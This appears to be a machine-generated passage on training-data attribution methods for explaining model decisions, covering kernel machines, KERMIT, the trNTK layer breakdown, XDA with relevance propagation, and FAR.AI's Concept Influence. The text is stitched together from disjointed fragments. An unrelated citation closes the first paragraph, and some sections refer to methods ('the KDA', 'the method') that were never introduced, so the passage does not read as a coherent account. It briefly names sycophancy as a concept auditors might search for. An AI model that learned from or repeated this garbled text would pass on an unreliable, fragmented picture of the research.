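Adding up the contributions of training examples gives the same score as adding up the contributions of text fragments. Suppose 1,000 training questions each contribute 0.0025 to a Number score of 2.5, and 0.002 of each contribution comes from the phrase "How many". Any five questions cover 0.5% of the score, while that one phrase covers 80%. A decision can therefore depend on thousands of examples and still have a short explanation. *Learning primal-dual sparse kernel machines* (2021) aims for both few stored examples and few features in each.

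The kernels in the KDA are harder to break down because they also match different words by their vectors, and a reader can't tell from the vectors why two words match.

KERMIT, which Zanzotto and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines a transformer with an encoding of the sentence's parse tree and uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to colour the parts of the tree that influenced the decision. A reader can see at a glance which phrases were important. However, the colours show only the parse tree's contribution to the decision, and the transformer may have contributed more.

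A gradient kernel gives only a number for how similar two texts are, with no comparable list. Engel and colleagues calculate the trNTK as a sum over the network's layers, so an auditor could report how much of the similarity came from each layer. In the small film-review classifier, the reviews containing "excellent" and "five stars" were similar only because of the last layer. This breakdown shows where in the network the similarity arises, but not what the two texts have in common.

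Yolcu and colleagues' XDA method traces similarities between final embeddings back to both inputs. It starts LRP from a training example's attribution and runs it twice, once to the new input and once to the training example. In one case, a network correctly recognised a wolf although the animal's eyes and snout counted against that label. The strongest opposing examples were all foxes, and XDA highlighted their eyes and snouts too. The network had apparently learned to associate that kind of face with foxes.

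One test of the method used a handwritten 2. Three of its five most influential training digits shared its upper arc. Erasing the arc reduced the attributions of those three by about 67% on average, compared with 51% for the other two. Erasing the base instead reduced them by about 60% for the three and 70% for the other two. This is the expected result, but it comes from a single digit. On a transformer, the highlights would also depend on which LRP rules the developer chose. The highlights also lengthen the explanation again, because five training sentences become five pairs of highlighted texts.

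Highlights could at least expose superficial matches, which are common in text. *Concept Influence*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that rankings of influential training data often place texts that share words with the model's output above texts that caused the behaviour. On tasks that involve retrieving facts, a simple keyword search can do about as well as sophisticated methods. The paper proposes searching instead for training data related to a direction in the model's internal representations that stands for a concept, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This labels the result with a concept that readers can understand. But the auditor has to choose the concept, and a search for sycophancy will not reveal that the model was relying on something else that nobody had thought to look for.
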